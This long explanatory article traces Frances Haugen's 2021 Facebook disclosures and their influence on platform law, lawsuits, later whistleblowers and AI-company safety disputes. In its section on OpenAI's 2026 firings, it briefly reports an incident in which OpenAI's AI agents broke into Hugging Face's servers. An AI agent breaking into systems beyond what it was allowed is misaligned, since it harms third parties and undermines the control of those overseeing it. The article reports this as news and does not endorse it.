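# Frances Haugen's influence on tech whistleblowing and AI governance

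## What Haugen disclosed in 2021 and what she asked lawmakers to do

In 2021, Frances Haugen, an American engineer and former product manager at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, gave a large collection of internal company documents to Congress, the Wall Street Journal and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell their investors. The Journal based its Facebook Files series on them, and from late October a group of other news outlets published further reports, the Facebook Papers. Her case has since become a reference point in debates about platform law, protection for whistleblowers (insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to regulators, lawmakers or the public) and, from 2024, how governments should oversee companies that build advanced AI.

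### The end of civic integrity, and the documents

Before Facebook, Haugen had worked at Google, Yelp and Pinterest, mostly on ranking, the software that sets the order in which people see search results or posts. She joined Facebook in 2019 to lead product work on civic misinformation and later moved to counter-espionage, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023), the printed record of her testimony of 5 October 2021. Her first team had to deal with false stories in the many countries where Facebook had no outside fact-checkers. In WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer*, she said she realized within a couple of months that she could not do this, because the company counted a story as false only after a fact-checker had ruled on it.

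Haugen was moved to act after the US election of November 2020, when Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which worked on election interference and misinformation. TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen's Decision to Take on Facebook* recounts that the team's leader had asked its members to take an oath to put the public good before the company's interest. Haugen and many former colleagues felt betrayed by the breakup. Facebook denies that it dissolved the team and says it spread the members across the company to widen their influence. Haugen told senators that her next group, a unit of seven drawn mostly from civic integrity, had emptied within six weeks, about half a year after the reorganisation. By then she had concluded that reform would have to come from outside the company.

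Haugen resigned in May 2021. Before leaving, she searched Facebook's internal employee forum, following the careers of safety colleagues she admired and collecting their slide decks, research briefs and policy proposals. The collection therefore leans towards the work of people whose job was to find harm. It is good evidence of what they told the company, but not of what Facebook's research found on balance.

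Accounts of the collection's size differ, partly because some are in pages and others in documents. WBUR reports 22,000 pages, TIME reports "tens of thousands of pages", and some accounts give 21,000 documents. The figures of 22,000 pages and 21,000 documents can both be right only if nearly every document was a single page, so one of them may well have the wrong unit.

### Engagement-based ranking and the change of 2018

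Haugen's main charge concerned engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to react, comment or share. When someone opens Facebook, the software starts with a pool of posts, 100,000 or more by Haugen's account. It predicts how the user will respond to each one, weights some responses more heavily than others, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

In January 2018 Facebook changed the software's goal. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that posts likely to start conversations would get priority. The software already counted reactions, comments and shares, so only the goal and the weights changed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change was meant to improve users' well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Journal's article on the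 change, found another motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

The new goal was a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, gives the weights for the first half of 2018. A like earned 1 point. An emoji reaction earned 5, as did a reshare without added text, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and five words or so were enough to make a comment significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for the closeness of the two people, for instance 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. (Hagey and Horwitz report the invitation replies differently, which makes no difference to the argument.)

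In an invented example, one post is a photo of a garden that many people like. The other is a furious post about a school board. Fewer people see it, but many of those who do argue about it. Everyone involved is a close friend, so the multiplier changes nothing.

| Interaction | Points each | Garden photo | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 20 likes = 20 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 10 "love" = 50 | 30 "angry" = 150 |
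| Reshare without text | 5 | none | 8 reshares = 40 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1 comment = 30 | 13 comments = 390 |
| Total | | 211 interactions, 280 points | 71 interactions, 600 points |

The angry post scores more than twice as many points with a third as many interactions. It would still win with 300 points if the people arguing belonged to the same group, but would lose with 180 if they were strangers. The real system ranked posts by predicted interactions rather than final counts, but it created the same incentive to write posts that seemed likely to start an argument rather than posts that people would merely like.

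Most of the angry post's points come from comments, which some of the coverage obscured. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* put the emoji in its headline. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the fivefold weight applied to every new emoji, including "love", and the Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The objection is sound but limited. Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to 1.5 points and, in the autumn of 2020, planned to set it at zero. A weight of zero would reduce the angry post in the example from 600 points to 450, still well ahead of the garden post.

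Most of the evidence on whether the change made Facebook angrier in practice is testimony that Facebook's staff collected. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to the company in 2018 that divisive posts were doing best. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Publishers and parties had their own reasons to blame Facebook, as Hagey and Horwitz note of BuzzFeed. An internal analysis from November 2018 is harder to attribute to self-interest. A Facebook researcher looked at links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that posts with more negative comments drew more clicks.

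Staff also proposed remedies, including dropping the boost for posts that the software expected to be reshared in long chains. Facebook did this for civic and health content in the spring of 2020. When the integrity team asked to extend the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch it if it significantly reduced MSI, according to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who had briefed him. Haugen told the senators that he had refused the change even for countries at risk of violence. The Journal's account is milder, mentioning changes already under way in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

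Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. *Whistleblower says Facebook routinely chose 'profit over safety'* (Bauder and Liedtke, 2021) reports that Nick Clegg, the company's vice president for global affairs, told employees that the evidence did not show that social media was the primary cause of polarisation. Both statements may be true without answering the charge. A commentary from the London School of Economics noted that nobody had accused Facebook of creating the forces of polarisation, only of amplifying them for its own benefit.

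Haugen described these problems as Facebook's failure to manage its AI systems. The company used one set of models to choose posts and relied on another to catch the harmful posts that the first set promoted, an attitude she summed up to the senators as "the AI will save us". She said Facebook's own research showed that its systems caught 3 to 5% of hate speech and were never likely to catch more than 10 to 20%. Coverage was thinner outside English. In Ethiopia, she said, the safety systems worked in two of six languages. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Frances Haugen* (2022) records a Cambridge talk in which she estimated that Facebook had about 160 such systems for American English and might run only four or five in another language it claimed to support. The company answered that it had specialised teams for at-risk countries and spent $5 billion a year on safety.

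### The research on teenagers

The findings about Instagram, which Facebook owns, drew the most attention in Washington. Michigan Public's *Here are 4 key points from the Facebook whistleblower's testimony* (2021), a report by NPR, lists them. In one survey, 13.5% of teenage girls in the UK said their suicidal thoughts became more frequent after they started using Instagram. In another study, 17% of teenage girls said their eating disorders got worse after using it. About 32% said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

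These self-reports are useful for knowing what girls believed caused their distress. They cannot show how the same girls would have fared without Instagram, because this kind of survey has no comparison group. A girl whose illness was worsening anyway might reasonably connect it with the app she looked at all day. The suicide figure also changed meaning as people repeated it. At the hearing, Senator Ted Cruz quoted a report that 13% of British users and 6% of American users "traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram". This is a much stronger claim than that existing suicidal thoughts had become more frequent, and it is about users in general.

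Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, had testified to the same subcommittee five days before Haugen. She disputed that the research showed Instagram caused suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and denied that the company had hidden the research, according to *Frances Haugen*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports insiders with concerns about AI. After Haugen's hearing, Zuckerberg wrote that critics had taken the research out of context to build a false story that the company did not care, and asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it. Facebook also cited other internal findings that young people who used Instagram felt more connected to their peers.

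Davis was right that the leaked surveys do not settle the question of causation. But Haugen chiefly accused Facebook of knowing it had reason for concern and misleading senators when they asked about children's safety. To support that accusation, it is enough that the company had the surveys and did not share them. The reply about context is harder to judge, because only Facebook could supply the rest of the research. Haugen conceded to Cruz that she did not know what the studies outside her collection had found.

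While Haugen was still testifying, Stone wrote that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic" from her job. Haugen herself told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that she had never worked directly on teenagers' mental health and had read research that anyone in the company could open. This makes her a weaker witness to why executives acted as they did on Instagram, but it does not weaken the documents as evidence. She did speak from experience about ranking and misinformation.

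### The route through the SEC

Haugen said that as an employee she had known of no outside body to which she could safely report what she had read. She wrote to Senator John Thune that a bus driver or a hospital worker would find a phone number for safety concerns on the break-room wall. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit legal organisation that represented her without charge, used securities law to give her a way to report. Listed companies may not mislead their investors, so her lawyers compared Facebook's public statements with its internal research and filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. The complaints covered topics including how much hate speech the company removed, what it knew about Instagram and body image, and how organisers of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had used the platform. They are allegations, and regulators had not said by the time of the hearing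 how they would respond.

In legal terms, Haugen had turned a worry about teenagers' safety into a claim on behalf of shareholders. This gave her the protection from retaliation that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provide to people who report securities violations. Experts told NPR that federal law covered her in giving documents to the SEC and Congress, but that her leaks to the press might still expose her to a lawsuit. A Facebook executive was already calling the documents "stolen", but the company never sued. Haugen also said that employees of companies without publicly traded shares seemed to have no such protection, and she asked Congress to extend it to them at a minimum.

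Haugen had financial resources that most employees lack. She told the New York Times that she had bought cryptocurrency "at the right time". Luminate, a philanthropic organisation backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, paid for her tour of European parliaments in autumn 2021. Luminate says it began working with her only after she had gone public.

### What she asked for, and what she opposed

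Haugen based her proposals to the Senate on the complaint that nobody outside Facebook could check what it said. She compared its regulators to a transport department that can watch cars drive down the highway but isn't allowed to crash-test them. She wanted a dedicated federal body to oversee such companies, where people with her kind of training could work for a time after leaving the industry. She argued that almost everyone who could understand the companies' experiments had learned to do so while working there.

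She was more exact about data, especially in her written answers. She said Facebook should publish a tenth of all public posts seen by more than 1,000 people, along with information about how they spread, without exposing private users. It should list its automated safety systems for each language and report how well each one worked. It should also release the code behind any statistics it gave out, because she thought the company chose assumptions that suited it. She would have let Facebook keep research private for a year, or perhaps 18 months, before making it public.

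Outside checks recur throughout Haugen's 2021 proposals, but independent audits, meaning examinations by people the company does not control, appear only briefly. Her prepared statement says regulators could not even see the company's data on product safety, much less audit it. The Senate record does not specify who would conduct audits, how often or against what standard. AIWI lists independent audits of internal data among the proposals she made in interviews around that time, so she was already suggesting them in 2021, though they were not yet central to her case, as they were for AI companies in 2026.

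She also asked Congress to change Section 230, the law that shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so that companies would be legally responsible for their ranking decisions. She had warned in her prepared statement that changing Section 230 would not be enough, but the two positions are compatible if legal liability supplements transparency. For the product, she favoured ordering posts largely by time and adding small obstacles, such as making people open a link before they share it. These measures work in every language and don't require anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable.

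Haugen opposed breaking up the company, then a popular demand in Washington. She told Senator Todd Young that the problem was the design of the algorithms, which each part of a divided company would keep. She also argued that advertisers would probably follow Instagram, leaving Facebook with less money for safety in the countries where it was effectively the whole internet.

### Effect, connection and likeness

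Much of what came after 2021 resembles what Haugen did or asked for, and accounts of her influence tend to count all of it. It helps to distinguish attributed effects, connections and likenesses. An attributed effect is a change that someone involved, such as a lawmaker, a company or a later whistleblower, traces to her disclosures on the record. A connection exists when people or organisations from her case also work on another, as when the same lawyers or funders take up a new client, even if nobody credits her with the outcome. A likeness is a resemblance that commentators have noticed where there is no attribution or connection.

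AIWI says her evidence "fed into" the EU's Digital Services Act, but European lawmakers were already finishing their text when she arrived to advise them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told Haugen that other insiders in the technology industry wanted to come forward and that she was leading by example. If an employee later took safety documents to Congress, that would fit what he said, but it would confirm Haugen's influence only if the employee said her example had played a part.

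## New platform laws and later whistleblowers, 2021 to 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the UK's Online Safety Act both existed in draft before Haugen went public. The European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, while she still worked at Facebook, and the British government presented its draft bill on 12 May 2021, four months before the first Facebook Files article. Accounts of her career often say that her testimony "directly shaped" both laws. If she shaped either one, she did so by changing the draft or making it easier to pass.

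### The Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest requirements apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook and Instagram. Every year, these platforms must assess how their services, including their ranking software, could spread illegal content, distort elections or harm minors, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also pay an outside firm to audit their compliance. If the auditor's opinion is less than positive, the company has a month to explain what it will fix or justify not making changes.

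The platform must also give researchers who study these risks access to its data. For data that is not public, a researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the Irish one in Meta's case. The regulator checks the applicant's independence, funding and data security, and then requires the platform to provide the data. A company that breaches the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

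These duties resemble what Haugen asked of Congress, but the Commission had already written most of them into its proposal.

| Subject | Proposal, December 2020 | Adopted law, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on the risks |
| Independent audit | Every year, at the platform's expense | The same, with stricter rules on the auditor's independence |
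| Data for researchers | University researchers, through a regulator | Other non-profit research organisations too, plus wider access to public data |
| Moderation by language | No such duty | Platforms report moderation staff and accuracy for each official EU language |

The language rule is the closest match to Haugen's own proposals, since she had wanted Facebook to report on its safety systems for each language. It is the change she is most likely to have influenced, but the resemblance alone does not prove that she did.

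Haugen spoke to committees of the European Parliament on 8 November 2021. EUbusiness' *EU digital rules can be global ‘game changer’* (2021) reports that she praised the draft law for staying neutral about content and warned against exemptions for media organisations and trade secrets. Some publishers and lawmakers wanted an exemption that would stop platforms from moderating news outlets' posts, but the final law does not contain one. Groups that work against disinformation had also opposed it, so she can claim only part of the credit. She had less success on trade secrets, because a platform can still ask the regulator to amend a data request that would expose them, as it could under the original draft.

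The clearest credit Haugen received from a lawmaker was for adding momentum. Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the Parliament who met her in Brussels that day, said that Haugen had "strengthened the idea that we need strong legislation", according to Walt (2021), in *‘Create a game changer for the world’*. Geese added that support from an American insider was encouraging Europe to go ahead. Walt also reports that Haugen's arrival sidelined a DSA vote planned for the same day, which might have exposed divisions among lawmakers, and that her testimony contained little she had not already told Congress and the British Parliament. Geese already wanted strict rules, so her remark is weak evidence that Haugen changed minds, though it does credit Haugen with a modest effect. The Parliament adopted its position in January 2022 by 530 votes to 78, a margin wide enough that the law would probably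 have passed without Haugen.

Haugen kept lobbying after the hearing. In March 2022 she argued in the Financial Times for giving civil society organisations access to platform data, and that May she advised a parliamentary committee on putting the law into practice, according to *The Facebook Files, One year later* by Delphine Halgand-Mishra and Tyler Shultz. Halgand-Mishra runs The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Shultz exposed fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, so both had reason to want Haugen's case to count as a success. The Parliament's January text had already extended data access beyond universities, and Haugen's article defended that position during the final negotiations, which ended in April.

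In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### The Online Safety Act

In July 2021 the UK Parliament set up a joint committee to examine the draft bill and report by 10 December. Haugen appeared on 25 October, and the UK Parliament transcript lists her as the only witness at a session of 39 questions. This gave her unusual prominence in a large inquiry. In *Carnegie UK responds to the report of the Joint Committee*, Perrin, Woods and Walsh (2021) count more than 50 witnesses and 230 written submissions.

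In London, Haugen criticised the draft bill for leaving out paid advertising. She argued that engagement-based ranking affects adverts as well as ordinary posts, and makes a divisive advert cheaper to run than a sympathetic one. The committee recommended bringing paid advertising into the bill, and in March 2022 the government added a duty to tackle fraudulent adverts. That duty is weak evidence of Haugen's influence, because it addressed her complaint less directly than that of Martin Lewis, a consumer finance campaigner whose face scammers often used and who had pressed for action on fraud for years. UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) lists both as witnesses on 26 May 2022, when a committee was examining the revised text.

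The bill became law in October 2023. As the May 2021 draft had already proposed, it requires platforms to assess the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, taking their algorithms into account. It does not require a yearly independent audit, and it gave researchers no right to data, though a 2025 law allows ministers to create one. In November 2022 the government had also dropped planned duties on content that is legal but harmful to adults. Those duties would have covered much of what Haugen said about anger and misinformation. She was a prominent witness for a bill that the government already supported, and "directly shaped" therefore describes the British law even less accurately than the European one.

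### The bills in Congress

In 2021 WIRED published a prediction that Haugen's disclosures would have "zero impact on regulation". The Observer's *Whistleblowing requires courage, but don’t expect Facebook to change its ways* was also doubtful, noting that Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance had led to inquiries in many countries but changed very little in the United States. Both forecasts have been largely right about Congress.

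Haugen backed the Kids Online Safety Act, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn introduced in February 2022. They led the subcommittee that had heard her testify four months earlier, and the bill came out of its hearings on children and social media. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features so that they do not contribute to listed harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it.

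The duty of care divided the chambers again in 2026. In June the House passed its own package, 267 to 117, after removing the provision, which senators call essential, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, sending it to the Senate floor with its differences from the House bill unresolved, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*.

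The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which she also supported, would require platforms to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. It grew out of a proposal by Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who had been trying to get such data from Facebook since 2018. Senators announced it in December 2021 and reintroduced it in 2023, but it did not pass in that Congress. Halgand-Mishra and Shultz write that lawmakers introduced bills "based on her recommendations". That is a fair description of the Kids Online Safety Act, whose sponsors had questioned her, but it overstates her influence on the data-access plan, which Persily had been developing independently.

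### The whistleblowers who followed

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had been Twitter's head of security, used almost the same route as Haugen. In July 2022 he filed complaints with the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, alleging that Twitter had misled regulators and its own board about serious security failings. The press reported the complaints in August, and he testified to the Senate in September. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. Whistleblower Aid represented him, as it had Haugen. Her case had helped make the organisation known and had tested the method of turning a safety complaint into a securities complaint, though this does not establish that her example moved Zatko to act.

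Arturo Béjar raised his concerns inside Facebook before going public. He had been an engineering director there until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram users' well-being, after his teenage daughter began receiving unwanted sexual advances on the app. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified, he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives about a large internal survey. About one in eight users aged 13 to 15 had reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week. Béjar saw too little change, took his account to the Wall Street Journal and testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2023. His concerns predated Haugen's disclosures and came from his daughter's experience and two years of his own work. The survey also dealt with a different problem from the body-image research Haugen had disclosed.

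Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, left in 2017. She filed a complaint with the SEC in 2024 and published a memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta quickly used a non-disparagement agreement she had signed to obtain an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting the book. She testified to a Senate subcommittee that April, mainly about Facebook's efforts to enter China, and Meta called her testimony false. Like Haugen, she went to the SEC and Congress, but the public account of her case shows no firmer link to Haugen.

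Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former researchers on Meta's virtual-reality products, testified in September 2025. They belonged to a group of current and former employees who had given documents to Congress with Whistleblower Aid's help. Their case has the most specific link to Haugen of all the later cases, because part of their complaint was about how Meta responded to her.

Senators named Haugen as a predecessor when they heard from later witnesses. That was the senators' view of the sequence, and none of the motives described above depends on her.

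### What Meta did with its research

The New York Times reported in October 2021 that Facebook, to reduce leaks, was restricting access to some safety discussions on the internal forum where Haugen had found her documents. This is one of the best-documented effects of her disclosure, though surely not one she wanted.

Sattizahn, Savage and their colleagues went much further, alleging that Meta restricted and doctored safety research after Haugen's leak. According to The Washington Post's account of the documents, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, about six weeks after the leak. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, which could make findings confidential as legal advice, and avoid blunt words such as "illegal". Lawyers then screened, edited and sometimes blocked studies of young people in virtual reality. Sattizahn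 also said a manager ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten.

Meta replied that the examples had been stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of studies helps rebut the claim that research stopped, but it does little to rebut the claim that lawyers changed the findings, since a company could approve 180 studies and still have lawyers soften the findings of each one.

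Meta may already have been dropping unwelcome research a year before the Facebook Files. Plaintiffs in a US lawsuit alleged in November 2025 that the company had abandoned a study in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed. If the plaintiffs are right, Haugen's leak may have spread and formalised an existing practice rather than started it.

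Even so, disclosure can lead a company to write less down. An employee who finds a danger then has less to show a regulator, and colleagues have less to work with. The DSA reduces this incentive a little by requiring a platform to produce a risk assessment and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. However, the law cannot make the company look hard for harms, and an auditor who relies on the company's own studies will have the same gaps in evidence.

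### The lawsuits

The effect of Haugen's disclosures is easier to trace in US courts than in Congress. CBS's *60 Minutes* reported in 2022 that the lawyer Matthew Bergman founded the Social Media Victims Law Center after reading the Facebook Papers. His firm later represented well over a thousand families. Pascual (2026) writes in *We are worse off today than when I leaked the Facebook documents* that Haugen's evidence "helped many parents connect the dots" between their children's problems and social media.

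State attorneys general were uneasy about Instagram before Haugen appeared, and in May 2021, 44 of them asked Facebook to drop a planned version for younger children. But according to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, the investigation that led to the states' 2023 federal lawsuit followed newspaper reports that began with the Journal's. In August 2026, a week into the trial, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. It also agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. Béjar had testified the week before that the company put profits ahead of safety.

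The payment equals about 8% of Meta's revenue for 2025. Because the case ended in a settlement, the jury never decided whether Instagram had harmed teenagers.

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about children's safety. In August, a judge ordered it to pay another $567 million for measures to address the harm, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The state had gathered much of its evidence itself, partly through decoy accounts that posed as children.

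A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the $6 million award. Meta appealed in July, followed by YouTube, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). During jury selection for the next Los Angeles trial, Meta settled with an 18-year-old plaintiff from Mississippi, but her case against Snap went ahead, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026).

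The largest judgment, which has the weakest tie to Haugen, came on 21 October 2026, when a judge in a separate New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the jury had found nearly 43.9 million violations. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been about $219 billion, but the judge reduced it to about $570 per violation. He relied on 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and on Facebook's conduct after Cambridge Analytica, the 2018 scandal over the harvesting of users' data. The charge that executives kept making promises after employees had warned them closely resembles Haugen's complaints to the SEC, but Hendricks does not connect her with the case. Meta has signalled that it will appeal, and the state's attorney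 general expects that an appeal could take three or four years. The judge has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor that the state wants.

Halgand-Mishra and Shultz also credit Haugen's revelations with a part in the 2022 British inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed large amounts of material about self-harm. The coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Haugen had met Molly's father to offer support, but the posts from Molly's own accounts were much more direct evidence. Plaintiffs in the American cases could also eventually compel Meta to produce records and witnesses. Haugen's documents mattered most at the beginning, when lawyers and officials were deciding whether there was a case to bring.

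### Whether others could do the same

Thomas Olesen of Aarhus University argues in *Big Tech whistleblowing* (2025) that whistleblowing in large technology companies is a category of its own. He bases the argument on Haugen's memoir, *The Power of One*. He distinguishes the industry from oil, drugs and tobacco because its technology is opaque and intangible, and because its pursuit of profit affects democracy and how people communicate. He describes a "paradox of visibility", in which the public increasingly depends on insiders to learn how these companies work, while the companies' properties and power limit what insiders can achieve.

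The point about opacity is persuasive, though the difference is one of degree, since tobacco companies also hid research. But an outside laboratory could buy a cigarette and test it. Outsiders cannot buy Facebook's ranking system to test, and because each user sees a different feed, even millions of users cannot easily compare its effects. An insider's documents are therefore more valuable, but they are also harder for the public to interpret, as the confusion over the "angry" emoji showed.

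Olesen's account does not settle why Haugen had so much more impact than other insiders in the same industry. One objection to treating her as a model is that she had help that most of them lacked. She had free lawyers, her own savings, Luminate's support for her European tour, and a communications firm run by Bill Burton, a former spokesman for Barack Obama. Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist who had found governments using fake accounts to manipulate their citizens, gave evidence to the same British committee a week before Haugen but drew far less attention. Zhang had turned down about $64,000 in severance because accepting it would have limited what she could say.

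This weakens the inference that a brave employee with good evidence can expect similar results, though it does not make Haugen's documents less reliable, and her material was much broader than Zhang's. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook content in Kenya for a contractor, lost his job after trying to organise his colleagues and later sued Meta over working conditions. A US securities complaint was poorly suited to a labour dispute in Nairobi. Haugen appeared with him in June 2022 and, as Halgand-Mishra and Shultz recount, said the support she had received needed to reach workers far from the companies' headquarters.

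## How her case was used when AI company employees spoke out, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, the technology insiders who drew the most attention came from frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The first big dispute was over the agreements that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, required departing employees to sign.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

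Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years on governance and forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024, worried that the company was putting speed ahead of safety, and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have forbidden him to criticise it. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the shares he stood to lose at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed, so outsiders didn't know about it until he said he had refused to sign.

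Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI then promised not to cancel any former employee's vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to cancel shares. Vox later reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

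OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, ended the same month. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. William Saunders, a former member of the team, told senators that Sutskever, Leike and other key researchers left "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the Right to Warn letter, six of them anonymously. The signers asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.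 They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws deal with illegal activity and many of the risks were "not yet regulated". The signers acknowledged they were not the first to raise such issues, but did not name Haugen or anyone else.

They were connected to Haugen through their lawyer, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge. He had previously advised Haugen, the New York Times reported on the day of the letter. But Lessig approached Kokotajlo only after the Vox story, when Kokotajlo had already refused to sign. Kokotajlo said he refused because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. In this respect he was closer to Sophie Zhang, who turned down Facebook's severance money for much the same reason, than to Haugen.

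### The comparison with Facebook's safety team

A journalist made the clearest comparison with Haugen. On the day of the letter, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern that the newsletter had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritises their work for a while. Then executives lose interest, commercial pressure takes over and the team's funding shrinks. Some members speak out, and the company then disbands the team in a reorganisation, saying that safety is now everyone's job. "At Meta, this process gave us the whistleblower Frances Haugen", the newsletter concluded.

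Haugen's case does not quite follow the newsletter's sequence. Facebook broke up its civic integrity team before she went public, and the breakup was one of her reasons for doing so. OpenAI's case is closer to hers than to that sequence, because the company had already disbanded its superalignment team when the letter appeared.

Later cases fit less well. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only two or three people in its safety organisation for most of 2025, according to AIWI's *Case Studies*, so it had no sizeable team to deprive of resources. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower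 Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

In the autumn, news broke that OpenAI had fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI itself had brought in. METR was investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, and that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made colleagues more afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that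 the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, since sharing information with an outside evaluator can be good safety work and still break a company rule. OpenAI has not said what information it meant, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rule was reasonable or the breach serious. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. As in Haugen's case, safety staff fell out with their employer. But OpenAI removed three individuals rather than a team, and they published their letter only after losing their jobs.

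The comparison is also weak because it considers only people who became whistleblowers. David Evan Harris, a former Facebook employee, told the Senate in September 2024 that safety teams had shrunk dramatically across the technology industry in the previous two years. If losing a team reliably led employees to speak out as Haugen did, there should have been dozens of similar cases. Losing a team is a common grievance among whistleblowers, but it is a poor predictor of which employees will speak out.

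### What Haugen had and the signers lacked

Platformer's main complaint was that the letter disclosed so little. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. By contrast, readers who distrusted Haugen could still read the memos.

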